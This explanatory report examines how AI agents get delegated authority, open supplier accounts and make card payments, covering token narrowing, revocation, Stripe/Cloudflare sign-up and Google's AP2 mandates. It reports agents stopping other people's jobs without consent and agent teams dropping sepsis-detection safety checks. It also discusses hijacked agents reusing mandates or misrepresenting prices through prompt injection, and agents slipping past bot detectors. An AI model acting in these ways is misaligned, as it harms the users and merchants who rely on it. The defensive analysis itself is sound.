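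Another objection is that creating a narrower token does not cancel the original. In a reply to Niyikiza on a standards mailing list, Neil (2026) asked what would stop an agent further down from presenting one of the broader tokens it had received as part of the chain. Asor's answer is to tie every token to its holder's key, keep lifetimes short and allow early revocation. These measures make a copied token hard to use, but the lead agent keeps all its original permissions while its subagents work.

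### Signed delegation records

In ordinary token exchange, only the server writes the list of agents, and the lead agent leaves no evidence of its own that it delegated anything. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a signed record for each delegation. The record lists the two agents, the time and the permissions, and can include a short summary of the task. The server signs it, and the delegating agent can sign it too. If both sign, neither the server nor the agent can later invent or deny a delegation.

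Such a record would let the shop's owner find out which agent dropped the condition about automatic renewal, if the agents had included it among the limits or in the summary. The signature proves only that an agent's key signed the record, and the agent may still have misunderstood the owner.

Liu and colleagues also bring back a human checkpoint by letting the server pause a delegation and ask the user to approve it, for example when the task is high-risk or the receiving agent is unfamiliar or belongs to another company. This is a sensible place for a person to decide, because one answer covers everything the receiving agent does within its limits. But a lead agent that starts 30 subagents could produce 30 requests, and people approve frequent prompts without reading them. The proposal lets companies skip the pause when an earlier approval covers the delegation.

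### Revocation that reaches the whole chain

When the owner revokes the lead agent's token to stop the work, every agent below it should stop too. Asor's checks have this effect because a supplier rejects the whole chain if anyone has revoked a token in it. The owner can also revoke a single subagent's token, which stops that subagent and any agents it started.

Revoking a token may not stop purchases immediately, because a supplier that checks tokens without contacting a server relies on a saved list of revoked ones. If the supplier updates that list every five minutes, a faulty subagent can keep buying for up to five minutes after the owner revokes its token. Asor therefore recommends that tokens for individual actions last only seconds or minutes. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) instead describes revocation that spreads down the chain in real time. Asor notes that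 an online server can refuse a revoked token immediately, but it must be available at every step.

Tokens also expire at a set time, whether or not the task is done. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a token can remain valid after the work is finished or expire in the middle of it. Revocation only stops future actions, so the shop still owns whatever its agents have already bought.

### What is already in use

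Companies can use token exchange today. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) extends it to requests that pass from one company's systems to another's. By August 2026 this extension was in the final editing queue at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF reports "many implementations", including one in Keycloak, a program that companies use to manage sign-ins.

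The large cloud companies also limit what agents can do. According to Surapani and colleagues, Amazon restricts the categories of tools an agent can call, Google ties separate credentials to each tool, and Microsoft gives each agent a role with set permissions. None of these controls records which task justifies a call or what the person originally allowed, so an agent with permission to make payments can still make the wrong one.

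Dantuluri and Sundi examined three common frameworks for building agents, running a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three limited what an agent could do with delegated access. Their developers don't present them as security systems, and a company can add its own limits. The July 2026 version of MCP's rules is stricter because it restricts each token to one server, but it has no way to narrow authority from one agent to the next.

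Narrow-only tokens for agents and signed delegation records are still only proposals. The drafts by Niyikiza, Asor, and Liu and colleagues are individual submissions to the IETF and have no official standing. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed that the user's consent should name the specific agent, but the draft expired in February 2026. Google's payment protocol doesn't cover delegation between agents. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), whose employers include Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, explain in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* how to apply existing standards to agents. Their draft defines no new protocol and is the least ambitious of the proposals, but it has made the most institutional progress. An IETF working group has adopted it.

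### Thirty-one agents and one budget

Narrowing each token doesn't control what a group of agents spends in total. Suppose the lead agent starts five subagents and each starts five more, making 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents. If each agent can spend up to $100, together they can spend $3,100, although the owner agreed to $100. Another layer would add 125 agents and raise the total to $15,600.

All 31 tokens would pass the supplier's checks, because each token's $100 limit is no higher than its parent's. Asor's format restricts the length of a chain but not the number of subagents one agent can start, which the draft leaves to whoever issues the tokens. The draft suggests a maximum chain length of about five. With five subagents per agent, five levels allow 781 agents to spend a total of $78,100.

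The lead agent could divide the money instead. Equal shares would come to about $3.23 per agent, which keeps the total at $100 but leaves no agent able to buy a $10 domain. Unequal shares work better if the lead agent can predict how much each agent will need. A supplier also can't confirm that the shares add up to $100, because it sees only the chain of tokens presented to it and not the other branches.

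With one shared budget, every agent draws on the same $100. A central program tracks the balance and approves a purchase only if enough money is left. It has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise two subagents could each ask to spend $60 at the same moment, both find $100 available, and spend $120 between them. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes making this kind of reservation, against both a per-purchase limit and a total limit, before issuing a pass that works for only one action.

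An agent must then contact the central program before each purchase, which gives up the main convenience of narrow-only tokens. The delay is probably worth it for payments. The lead agent can still narrow its subagents' tokens, so one subagent can't spend the whole budget on something outside its task.

The same gap exists for information. Even if each tool has its own limit on what it may read, an agent can combine a calendar, a location history and a contact list to learn something that none of them contains. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems. A shared total is harder to define for facts than for dollars.

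### How agents share a limited resource

A shared budget prevents overspending, but the agents still have to decide who gets the money. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied this kind of decision in 77 simulated scenarios with up to five AI models. Each of their agents served a different person, whereas the shop's subagents all work for one owner, so the results apply most directly when agents from several people or companies interact.

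In 25 of the scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their overnight jobs. Each researcher had an agent with a list of jobs to run. Paliskara and colleagues compared these teams of agents with a single agent that served everyone, and scored each setup by the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result.

| | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages | One agent each, no messages |
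|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Other agents interfered with each other's work, since the tool let any agent stop any job. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Narrower permissions would prevent this but might make the group perform worse, because runs with interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

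Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped at every team size. With a lead instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. The lead helped whether it controlled the jobs itself or only gave advice, so the teams seem to have needed priority-setting more than central control.

A different problem appeared when agents placed a group food order or booked a trip together. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed runs, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the request was in that agent's working context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues then added a checkpoint that blocked the order until the agent had read its waiting messages. When they reran failed cases, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time with the checkpoint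 and 46% without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order made almost no difference here.

Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to create conflicts, so the results don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions alone raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent.

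### Who checks the whole job

Agents that work for the same principal can also leave important checks undone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. They tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and team design.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The test group had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and sending the others home cost $500 each. The average therefore came to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

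With three of the five models, teams sacrificed patients' safety far more than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. The gap was five points or less for the other two models. On a second task, a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's overall ability or from tests of a single agent.

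Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a psychology term for people's tendency to do less when others could also act. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, and were less likely to notice missed cases or try to fix them. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but that doesn't prove they caused it, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. For the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance.

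More checkpoints between agents didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having a reviewer approve each coder's part, sometimes with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, and also tried a group chat. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, averaged across models. Making one coder responsible for safety added 26 points on its own, and writing down the requirements added 15. The combination also worked best on the news task, though it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

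The safety lead had permission to change any file, no matter which coder wrote it. This conflicts with the rule that each subagent should get only the access its own part requires. Strictly narrowed tokens would limit the damage from a hijacked subagent, but might leave no agent able to test and repair the whole system. If the shop's owner wants one subagent to place trial orders and fix whatever fails, it will need access to the website, the database and the payment system. That access also makes it the most valuable subagent for an attacker to hijack.

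## Account creation by agents

A subagent that tests the shop's whole application needs accounts for a host, a database and a payment system. Somebody at the shop used to fill in the sign-up forms, which gave each supplier the details it needed to serve a customer and some evidence about who was signing up.

### What a sign-up form checked

| Part of the form | What it told the supplier | What it left open |
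|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation | Whoever signed up can read that inbox | Whose inbox it is |
| Code sent by text message | They have access to a phone number | Whether the number is theirs |
| CAPTCHA | The visitor is probably a person | Which person |
| Box under the terms | Somebody agreed to the contract | Whether they read it |
| Card details | A bank has accepted the cardholder as a customer | Whether the cardholder is the one typing |
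| Identity check, for some services | The details match a real person or company | What they will do with the account |

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to tell people from programs. In *Explaining CAPTCHA*, Rijo (2026) describes the original reasoning as economic: the task should be easy for a person but expensive enough for software that opening thousands of accounts is unprofitable. AltaVista, an early search engine, used distorted letters for this in 1997, but the reasoning no longer holds for them. Rijo cites a 2023 study with 1,400 participants in which programs read the letters correctly almost every time, while people did so 50% to 84% of the time.

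Many websites have since replaced puzzles with a score calculated in the background. The version of Google's reCAPTCHA released in 2018 rates each visitor from 0 to 1 using signals such as browser details and typing rhythm, and most websites use 0.5 as the cutoff. Cloudflare reported that its background check cut the average time a visitor spends on a challenge from 32 seconds to about one second. Faster checks are easier for customers, but they also remove most of the delay that puzzles imposed on anyone opening accounts in bulk.

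Some agents still can't get past a sign-up form. Field Notes Studio's *The Signup Wall*, an anonymous post from a company that says AI agents run it entirely, lists where its agents had to stop in one week. GitHub and GitLab, which store code, required a picture puzzle. Codeberg, a similar service, rejected the agents' email address because its domain was on a list of throwaway email domains. Other services required a code sent to a phone. These steps tested whether a person stood behind the account, not whether the agents could do the work.

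Some sign-up forms still require a person. The studio estimates that a person needs about two minutes to open such an account, after which the agents use it alone.

### How well websites recognise agents

Two academic studies from 2026 suggest that websites could recognise most current agents but often don't. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six AI agents could submit a three-field form, much like a simple sign-up, on copies of a small website behind different defences. Of 16 combinations of agent, model and settings, a set of free, open-source defences that included a CAPTCHA stopped 12, and a set built around Cloudflare's free products stopped 6. Two of the six agents got past every defence in at least one configuration.

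The same researchers then trained a program to classify each visitor as a person, an AI agent or an older automated tool, based on technical details of the visitor's connection and browser. It was correct 99.3% of the time. With the network address and provider alone, accuracy fell to 59.6%.

The 99.3% figure probably overstates what a real website could achieve. All the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux computers, so the data lacked the variety of phones, browsers and settings that real customers use. The program also learned from the same agents it was tested on, and several of those changed noticeably during the four-month study.

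*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents, which each completed about 1,000 tasks, with a more realistic group of people, 56 students on their own computers. Its classifier also considered how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. The paper reports F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Evidence used | Tasks like those in training | A new type of task |
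|---|---|---|
| Browser details | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The right-hand column matters more for sign-ups, because none of the three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum) was a sign-up. The classifier also needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance with both kinds of evidence, and a short sign-up form may take less time to complete.

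Wang and colleagues then switched on the two controls for AI traffic in Cloudflare's free plan. These fully blocked one of the seven agents, and the other six completed their tasks. The blocked agent was listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. They didn't test Cloudflare's paid products, and one of the two controls is meant for crawlers that collect web pages, not agents that fill in forms.

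Companies that sell bot detection publish more dramatic figures. Resemble AI tested six tools on disguised agents and reported that they caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of them, while its own product caught at least 98.8%. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, notes that the company gave neither a sample size nor the share of people its product wrongly flags. The Proof of Human comparison of October 2026, also from a company that sells detection, used only 20 trials per combination, so a measured rate of 50% could mean a true rate from about 30% to 70%.

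The missing error rate for people matters because most sign-ups may still come from people. Suppose a supplier gets 10,000 sign-ups a day, 100 of them from agents. A detector that catches 99% of agents but also flags 1% of people would block 99 agents and 99 customers. A supplier that doesn't want to turn away customers will make its detector more lenient, which lets more agents through.

Many websites do little to stop automated visitors. DataDome, another seller of detection, sent ten automated test visitors to 21,491 popular websites. It found that 65.3% of the sites stopped none of them and only 2.4% were fully protected (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). DataDome has an interest in making the problem look large, and the owner of a site that only publishes articles may see no reason to block anyone. A supplier would care more about login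 and sign-up pages, and the same report found that AI requests to login pages had grown eightfold in six months.

Even with better detection, websites would still have to decide what to do with the agents they find. Automated requests made up 57.4% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in the week to 5 June 2026, so automated visitors are no longer unusual. Fayolle and colleagues point out that some websites want to admit agents, for example to sell a train ticket, while keeping other bots out. The shop's hosting company also wants the shop's business, and mainly needs to know who will pay and who is responsible.

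### How the Cloudflare and Stripe protocol works

The sign-up protocol that Cloudflare and Stripe launched on 30 April 2026 answers those questions without a form. Stripe already has the shop owner as a customer, so it vouches for the owner to suppliers. The domain purchase would go like this:

1. The owner installs Stripe's command-line software, signs in to Stripe and tells the agent what to build.
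2. The agent runs a command that returns the catalog of services, with plans and prices, and picks Cloudflare's domain registration.
3. The agent asks to add that service. Stripe confirms to Cloudflare who the signed-in user is.
4. Cloudflare checks whether the user's email address already has an account. If it doesn't, Cloudflare opens one immediately. If it does, the owner has to grant access through OAuth.
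5. Cloudflare returns an access token. Stripe's software stores it in encrypted form and lets the agent use it.
6. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, which lets Cloudflare charge the owner's card without the card number passing to Cloudflare or the agent.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists the decision to merge new code into the application as a fourth step that still needs a person, along with the Stripe login, the terms and the payment method. The protocol doesn't require a person to make that decision, so whether one does depends on how the organization works.

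The shop uses the same sign-in and card for every later supplier. After the first purchase, accepting terms may be the only human step left, and for suppliers other than Cloudflare, the shop can turn on the setting that accepts them automatically. The agent can then open an account with a database company without anyone at the shop acting. Stripe also instructs agents not to send users to sign up by hand for services in the catalog.

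### What the $100 limit covers

The default limit of $100 a month per supplier protects an owner against some accidents. Patrick Hughes, a developer quoted by InfoQ, imagines an agent that keeps retrying a faulty request overnight and runs up $400 on a $5 task. If all the charges came from one supplier, the limit would stop them at $100.

The per-supplier limit is much weaker if an agent spreads its spending across suppliers. An agent that used every supplier in Stripe's catalog could spend over $6,000 a month without exceeding any single limit. Stripe recommends that owners who want a total budget set supplier limits that add up to it. This works if the owner knows in advance which suppliers the agent will use, but the protocol is designed so that the owner doesn't need to know.

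The $100 spending limit also doesn't stop cheap mistakes. In Cloudflare's demonstration video, the user asks for the domain superseal.club and the agent gets superseal.cc, as a commenter on the forum Hacker News noticed. A domain like this usually costs far less than $100. Someone typing the name into an order form might have noticed the mistake, though people misspell domains too.

Stripe warns developers not to assume that a service stays available once spending reaches the limit. A limit meant to restrain the agent could therefore take the shop's application offline during a busy month.

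### Changes since the launch

Banna announced that 16 more suppliers had joined, bringing the total to 49, including the website builder Wix. The current list also has WordPress.com, Squarespace, Twilio and GitLab. GitLab, whose puzzle stopped Field Notes Studio's agents, thus also offers its services to agents through Stripe. A supplier like this cares more about whether somebody it trusts has vouched for the customer than about whether a person or a program is signing up.

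Cloudflare also lets any platform with signed-in users, such as a company that makes a coding agent, vouch for them as Stripe does. The platform makes one request, and Cloudflare opens an account for the user and returns a token. Cloudflare itself vouches for its customers to PlanetScale, a database company whose databases they can create and pay for through their Cloudflare accounts.

Stripe is also testing a way for other platforms to open supplier accounts through Stripe. *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, Stripe's guide for companies invited to the test, describes a process that restores some of the sign-up form's checks. Depending on the country and type of account, Stripe may require the account owner's legal name, date of birth and a code sent by email. A supplier can also ask for verified details about the customer before accepting them.

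The guide also tells platforms to get a person's fresh approval before each step that changes something. For paid steps, the platform must show the supplier, price, terms and spending limit, and record who approved them and when. It must reload the catalog just before the purchase and ask for approval again if the price or terms have changed. The agent may not send requests to Stripe directly.

This would be a real checkpoint, and the number of requests looks manageable. If the shop's application needs four suppliers, the owner would approve ten requests: the project, the payment method, four connections and four services. Ten requests with prices in them are easier to read than hundreds of commands. But Stripe's example requests contain no evidence that anyone approved them, so Stripe appears to rely on the platform to have asked the owner. The stricter rules also apply only to these platforms,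 so an owner who uses Stripe's command-line software can still have it accept terms and confirmations automatically.

In May 2026, InfoQ found no system comparable to Cloudflare's at Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud services, all of which still required a person to create the account. Cloudflare has promised a fuller public specification, which would make it easier for others to adopt the protocol or build a rival. Some services instead charge agents for each request without opening an account.

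### What a supplier gains and loses

When a supplier relies on Stripe to vouch for a new customer, signing up takes less effort for both. E2B, which rents out isolated environments where agents can run code, explains that Stripe already knows who the user is and can charge them, so it can vouch for them to any supplier in the network. This gives the supplier much more assurance than an anonymous form with a confirmed email address. If the account causes trouble, the supplier can trace it to a Stripe customer, who probably has more to lose than someone with a throwaway email address.

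In return, the supplier gives up evidence it used to collect through its own signup form, such as the visitor's browser, behaviour and email domain, and whether they could enter a code sent to their phone. Under the protocol, it gets Stripe's statement about the user instead. How reliable that statement is depends on what Stripe checked, which can differ between customers.

A stolen login also does more damage. A thief who wanted accounts with 60 suppliers used to have to fill in 60 forms, which would have taken two hours at two minutes each, if no supplier became suspicious. A thief who takes over one Stripe login could have an agent request all 60 accounts in far less time, and each supplier would see a customer whom Stripe had confirmed. Stripe's single check, which is probably better, has replaced 60 independent checks, many of them poor.

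That check now happens when somebody registers with Stripe. Cloudflare opens a new account only if the user's email address doesn't already have one, so getting a hundred accounts this way would require Stripe to confirm a hundred different users. This is a stronger barrier than a puzzle if Stripe examines new customers carefully.

The identity check may weaken when other platforms start to vouch for users. A "signed-in user" can be someone with a verified passport or someone who confirmed an email address five minutes ago. Cloudflare asks interested platforms to contact it, so it can turn down those with weak checks, but each platform it accepts gives agents another way to open accounts. In Stripe's test, some platforms can sign users in themselves and skip Stripe's login. The supplier then relies on Stripe, which relies partly on the platform, although Stripe still requires the identity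 details and the emailed code.

Customers can become dependent on the company that vouched for them. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ recalled that the hosting company Fly.io used to open accounts with Sentry, an error-tracking service, that users could reach only through Fly.io and couldn't transfer. Stripe's software has a command that opens the supplier's own dashboard, which should reduce this problem. Leaving still takes some work, because the services keep running after a platform removes a supplier's connection to Stripe, and the supplier may not cancel the tokens it issued. The shop could go on paying for a database that no longer appears to be connected to anything.

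### The case for letting agents sign up

Supporters of agent sign-up can fairly compare it with the likely alternative. If an agent can't open the accounts it needs to set up an application, the owner may simply give it a password and a card number. The protocol instead gives the agent a token for each supplier and withholds the card number. It also ties each account to a known customer and limits spending. Stripe's software can list every connected supplier and what each one has charged, a record few small shops have when employees open accounts by hand.

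This defence is fairly convincing where the owner's money is concerned. The limit caps how much the owner can lose to mistakes with each supplier, and the owner can lower it. Stripe could fix the remaining problems, such as the lack of an overall budget across suppliers, by offering a shared limit.

The defence is weaker when the customer is the one committing fraud. Another commenter quoted by InfoQ joked that having to register domains by hand had been limiting their fraud. A fraudulent shop needs little more than a domain and a website, which cost far less than $100. Free plans don't require a payment method, so neither the card nor the spending limit restrains someone who uses only those plans. The link to a Stripe login remains, and it helps a supplier or the police find the fraudster afterwards if the identity behind the login is real.

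Manual sign-up never stopped determined fraudsters, but it did slow them down. A domain supplier could still delay them without bringing back the manual form, for example by limiting how many domains a new customer's agents can register in the first week, or by asking for an identity document before they register a tenth. Honest customers, such as a shop, would rarely notice because they need only one or two domains.

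## Card purchases by agents and proof of consent

A seller needs to know that the cardholder wants to pay. When people shop for themselves, sellers infer this from the click on the "buy" button. An agent can click the same button, so sellers, banks and card networks need other evidence of what the cardholder agreed to.

### What the click established

| Who relied on the click | What they could conclude | What they couldn't tell |
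|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Somebody saw the order and the total and chose to buy | Whether that person owned the card |
| Bank that issued the card | The cardholder took part, if the bank asked for a code | Which goods were in the order |
| Card network | Merchant and bank followed its rules for online payments | What the buyer meant to order |

When people placed their own orders, nobody needed a separate record of what they wanted, because they had just looked at the order. An agent may place the order hours after receiving the instruction, and only the agent has seen both. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) points out that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised.

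The click was fairly weak evidence of consent even before agents started buying things. A person could click without reading, a thief could click with a stolen card, and usually only the merchant had a record of what the page displayed. A good replacement could therefore provide stronger evidence.

### The five roles in Google's protocol

The most detailed public proposal for such a replacement is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025. Google released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, adding support for purchases made while the buyer is away, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. That version was still current in late August 2026. Google has given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, whose working groups are turning it into a standard.

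The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

| Role | What it does | Can a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product, puts together the order and buys it | Yes, AP2 expects this |
| Trusted surface | Shows the person what they are approving and gets their consent | No |
| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment, as a digital wallet does | Yes |
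| Merchant | Sets the price, signs the order and delivers the goods | Yes |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment for the merchant | Yes |

One company can play several or all of the five roles. In every role, ordinary program code must do the checks, even if a language model handles the conversation. For example, a shop can let a chatbot discuss discounts with the shopping agent, but it can't use the chatbot to check whether a signature is valid.

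AP2 is this strict because it treats every agent, including the buyer's own, as a potential attacker. The security chapter of its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* bases this on the assumption that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads.

### The consent screen

The trusted surface is the screen where the person gives consent. Ordinary code runs it, displaying the contents of the request and allowing a signature only after the person confirms, for instance with a fingerprint. If a language model ran the screen, a hijacked agent could show a price of $80 for shoes while the person approved a payment of $800.

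This rule separates the screen from the language model, but not from the company that makes the agent. The screen can belong to a bank's app, a separate wallet, a phone or a browser, but it can also be a fixed part of the shopping app itself.

It also matters whose key signs the consent. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In the first, a bank or other outside issuer gives the person a digital credential beforehand, which the person uses to sign. In the second, the agent's maker signs on the person's behalf after its own app has obtained consent. The person doesn't need a credential in advance, but the merchant has only the maker's word that the person agreed, much as suppliers rely on Stripe's word about a new customer. Each merchant also has to decide which makers to trust.

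The agent writes the text that the person approves, so a screen that displays this text accurately doesn't help if the agent misunderstood the request. AP2 therefore has the agent state its interpretation of the request before the person leaves. This checkpoint is useful if the person reads the statement.

### The checkout and payment mandates

A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a buyer has allowed an agent to buy and pay. AP2 splits it into a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and, in some cases, the card network. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 with a related shopping standard, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

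The split also protects privacy. The credential provider doesn't need to know which shoes the buyer is ordering, and the shop doesn't need to know the buyer's spending limit. A merchant that processes its own payments could still see the limit, but only after it has signed an order with a fixed price.

Both final mandates contain a digital fingerprint of the merchant's signed order. An agent can't move the approval to a different order, and the merchant can't later deny the items or the price. A buyer who clicked on a web page had no such proof unless they took a screenshot.

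AP2 has two modes. In the human-present mode, the agent assembles the order, then the person sees and approves exactly what they will get. This is close to ordinary online shopping, and according to the specification, a standard checkout page is often enough.

In a human-not-present purchase, the person approves conditions and doesn't see the final order. It works like this:

1. The person describes the task. The agent turns it into conditions and sends them to the trusted surface.
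2. The person reads the conditions and confirms. This creates two "open" mandates, which also contain the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them.
3. The person leaves. The agent finds a suitable offer, and the merchant signs an order for it.
4. The agent uses its own key to sign two "closed" mandates for that order.
5. The credential provider compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. If the payment meets the conditions, it releases a payment token.
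6. The merchant compares the order with the checkout mandates and passes the token to its processor, which checks the payment mandates again.
7. The merchant and the processor send back signed receipts.

The merchant can interrupt this process by returning an error if it can't tell whether the order meets the conditions. The person can then come back to approve the final order in human-present mode.

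### Shoes for up to $120

Suppose a runner asks an agent on Friday evening to buy one pair of a particular running shoe for no more than $120, from any of three named shops, within 24 hours. AP2 can express all of these conditions:

| Condition | How the mandates express it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of the right shoes | A list of acceptable product numbers and a quantity | Merchant |
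| One of three shops | A list of merchants in the checkout mandate and of payees in the payment mandate | Merchant, credential provider, processor |
| No more than $120 | A maximum amount in the payment mandate | Credential provider, processor |
| Within 24 hours | An expiry time on both mandates | Everyone who receives a mandate |

The card network, if it takes part, checks the same conditions as the credential provider.

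If the agent finds the shoes for $112 plus $10 for delivery, the credential provider should refuse because the $122 total is over the $120 limit. If the agent tries a fourth shop, both that shop and the credential provider should refuse. These checks are much stricter than a spending cap, which would allow any purchase under $120.

The check on the goods is less secure, because only the merchant does it. The credential provider sees the amount, the payee and the fingerprint of the order, but not the items in it. The merchant profits from the sale, so it has some reason to be lenient. It can pass the check to its payment processor, but the processor also works for the merchant.

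Even the price limit works only if every program reads the mandate the same way. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so $120 becomes 12000, but one example in its documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that copied this example would write 120, and a credential provider that followed the definition would read $1.20 and refuse every order. If the program wrote cents and the provider read dollars, the runner's limit would become $12,000. Testing would probably catch either error early, but the buyer never sees the number format that the limit depends on.

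### Orders that meet every condition and are still wrong

AP2's sample mandate for a pair of gold trainers gives the size, a women's 9, only in the product number. The title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". If an agent chose the wrong size and the consent screen showed only the title, the buyer could approve the purchase without being able to see the mistake. Every later check would then pass, because the order would match the product number in the mandate.

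The agent could also pay too much. If one named shop sells the shoes for $85 and another for $119, either order would satisfy the mandate. An attacker who controls text on the expensive shop's page might persuade the agent to buy there. According to the documentation, an agent may choose badly, but the conditions limit the damage. That is true of the price, since the runner can't lose more than $120 on one order.

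AP2's standard conditions don't cover returns or delivery dates. The shoes might arrive after the runner's race, or the shop might refuse to take them back. The conditions also don't include a delivery address, so a hijacked agent might order the right shoes at the right price and have them sent to somebody else. The merchant or the bank might notice an unfamiliar address, as they sometimes do today, but the mandates wouldn't require them to check.

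Companies can define new conditions, including one for the address. A merchant whose software doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed, which is the safe choice. But a buyer who adds an unusual condition may find no merchant that will complete the order unattended, so new conditions will be useful only after many merchants support them.

Specific product numbers are also a practical problem because shops often number their products differently. The mandate may need a separate entry for each of the three shops, and the agent has to look up the numbers before the runner signs. A vague request such as "some comfortable running shoes" doesn't fit this format well. According to AP2's documentation, merchants may call the buyer back when a request doesn't identify a specific product.

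People can also write mandates that are too broad. The general rules for mandates require an open mandate to include the agent's key, but make the conditions optional and only recommend a short expiry time. As written, they seem to allow a mandate with no price limit that never expires. A credential provider could refuse to accept one, and a well-designed consent screen could warn against it. Experience with Claude Code is discouraging, though, because nearly all the standing rules its users wrote for commands were unlimited in practice.

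### Using one mandate several times

The runner wants one pair of shoes. A hijacked agent could get a signed order from each of the three shops and use the same open mandate for all three, spending up to $360 in total. Each order meets every condition, and no shop can see what the agent has ordered from the other two.

AP2 forbids an agent that has presented a mandate for one order from using it for another unless it receives a receipt showing that the first order failed. But this rule depends on the agent's compliance, so it offers little protection if the agent is hijacked. The documentation makes this worse by assigning the duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, meaning the language model, which the same chapter treats as a potential attacker.

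Another chapter suggests a better approach, in which ordinary code guards the agent's key and checks each closed mandate before signing it. Even a fully hijacked language model then couldn't get a second signature. But the agent's maker has to build this safeguard, and a merchant can't see whether it did.

The credential provider is well placed to enforce the rule independently. All three payments in the example need a token from it and come with the same open mandate, so it only has to keep a record of the mandates it has seen. Under AP2, credential providers, networks and processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates or cancel tokens they have issued, so enforcement by anyone other than the agent is optional.

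This check can miss a duplicate payment if the runner allows payment from two wallets, because each wallet has access only to its own payments. A card network could still detect the duplicate if both cards belong to that network and it receives the mandates. Allowing only one card for each mandate would avoid the problem.

A wallet could probably make the check compulsory with conditions already in AP2. For repeat purchases, such as a monthly order of coffee, a mandate can limit the number of uses and the total budget. Whoever checks these limits has to keep count of earlier payments. If the runner's mandate allowed one use and a total budget of $120, the credential provider would have to refuse a second pair at $110, because the total would be $220. AP2 doesn't suggest this use of the repeat-purchase conditions, but their definitions don't seem to rule it out.

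### Delegation and disputes

AP2 leaves two important matters for later. One is delegation between agents, which the specification describes as conceptually possible but out of scope. An open mandate contains one agent's key, so a subagent that finds the shoes can't sign the order with its own key. The lead agent can sign every order itself, which keeps control in one place but makes that agent a bottleneck. It could instead share its key with the subagents, but that would hide which agent bought the shoes, just as a shared access token does.

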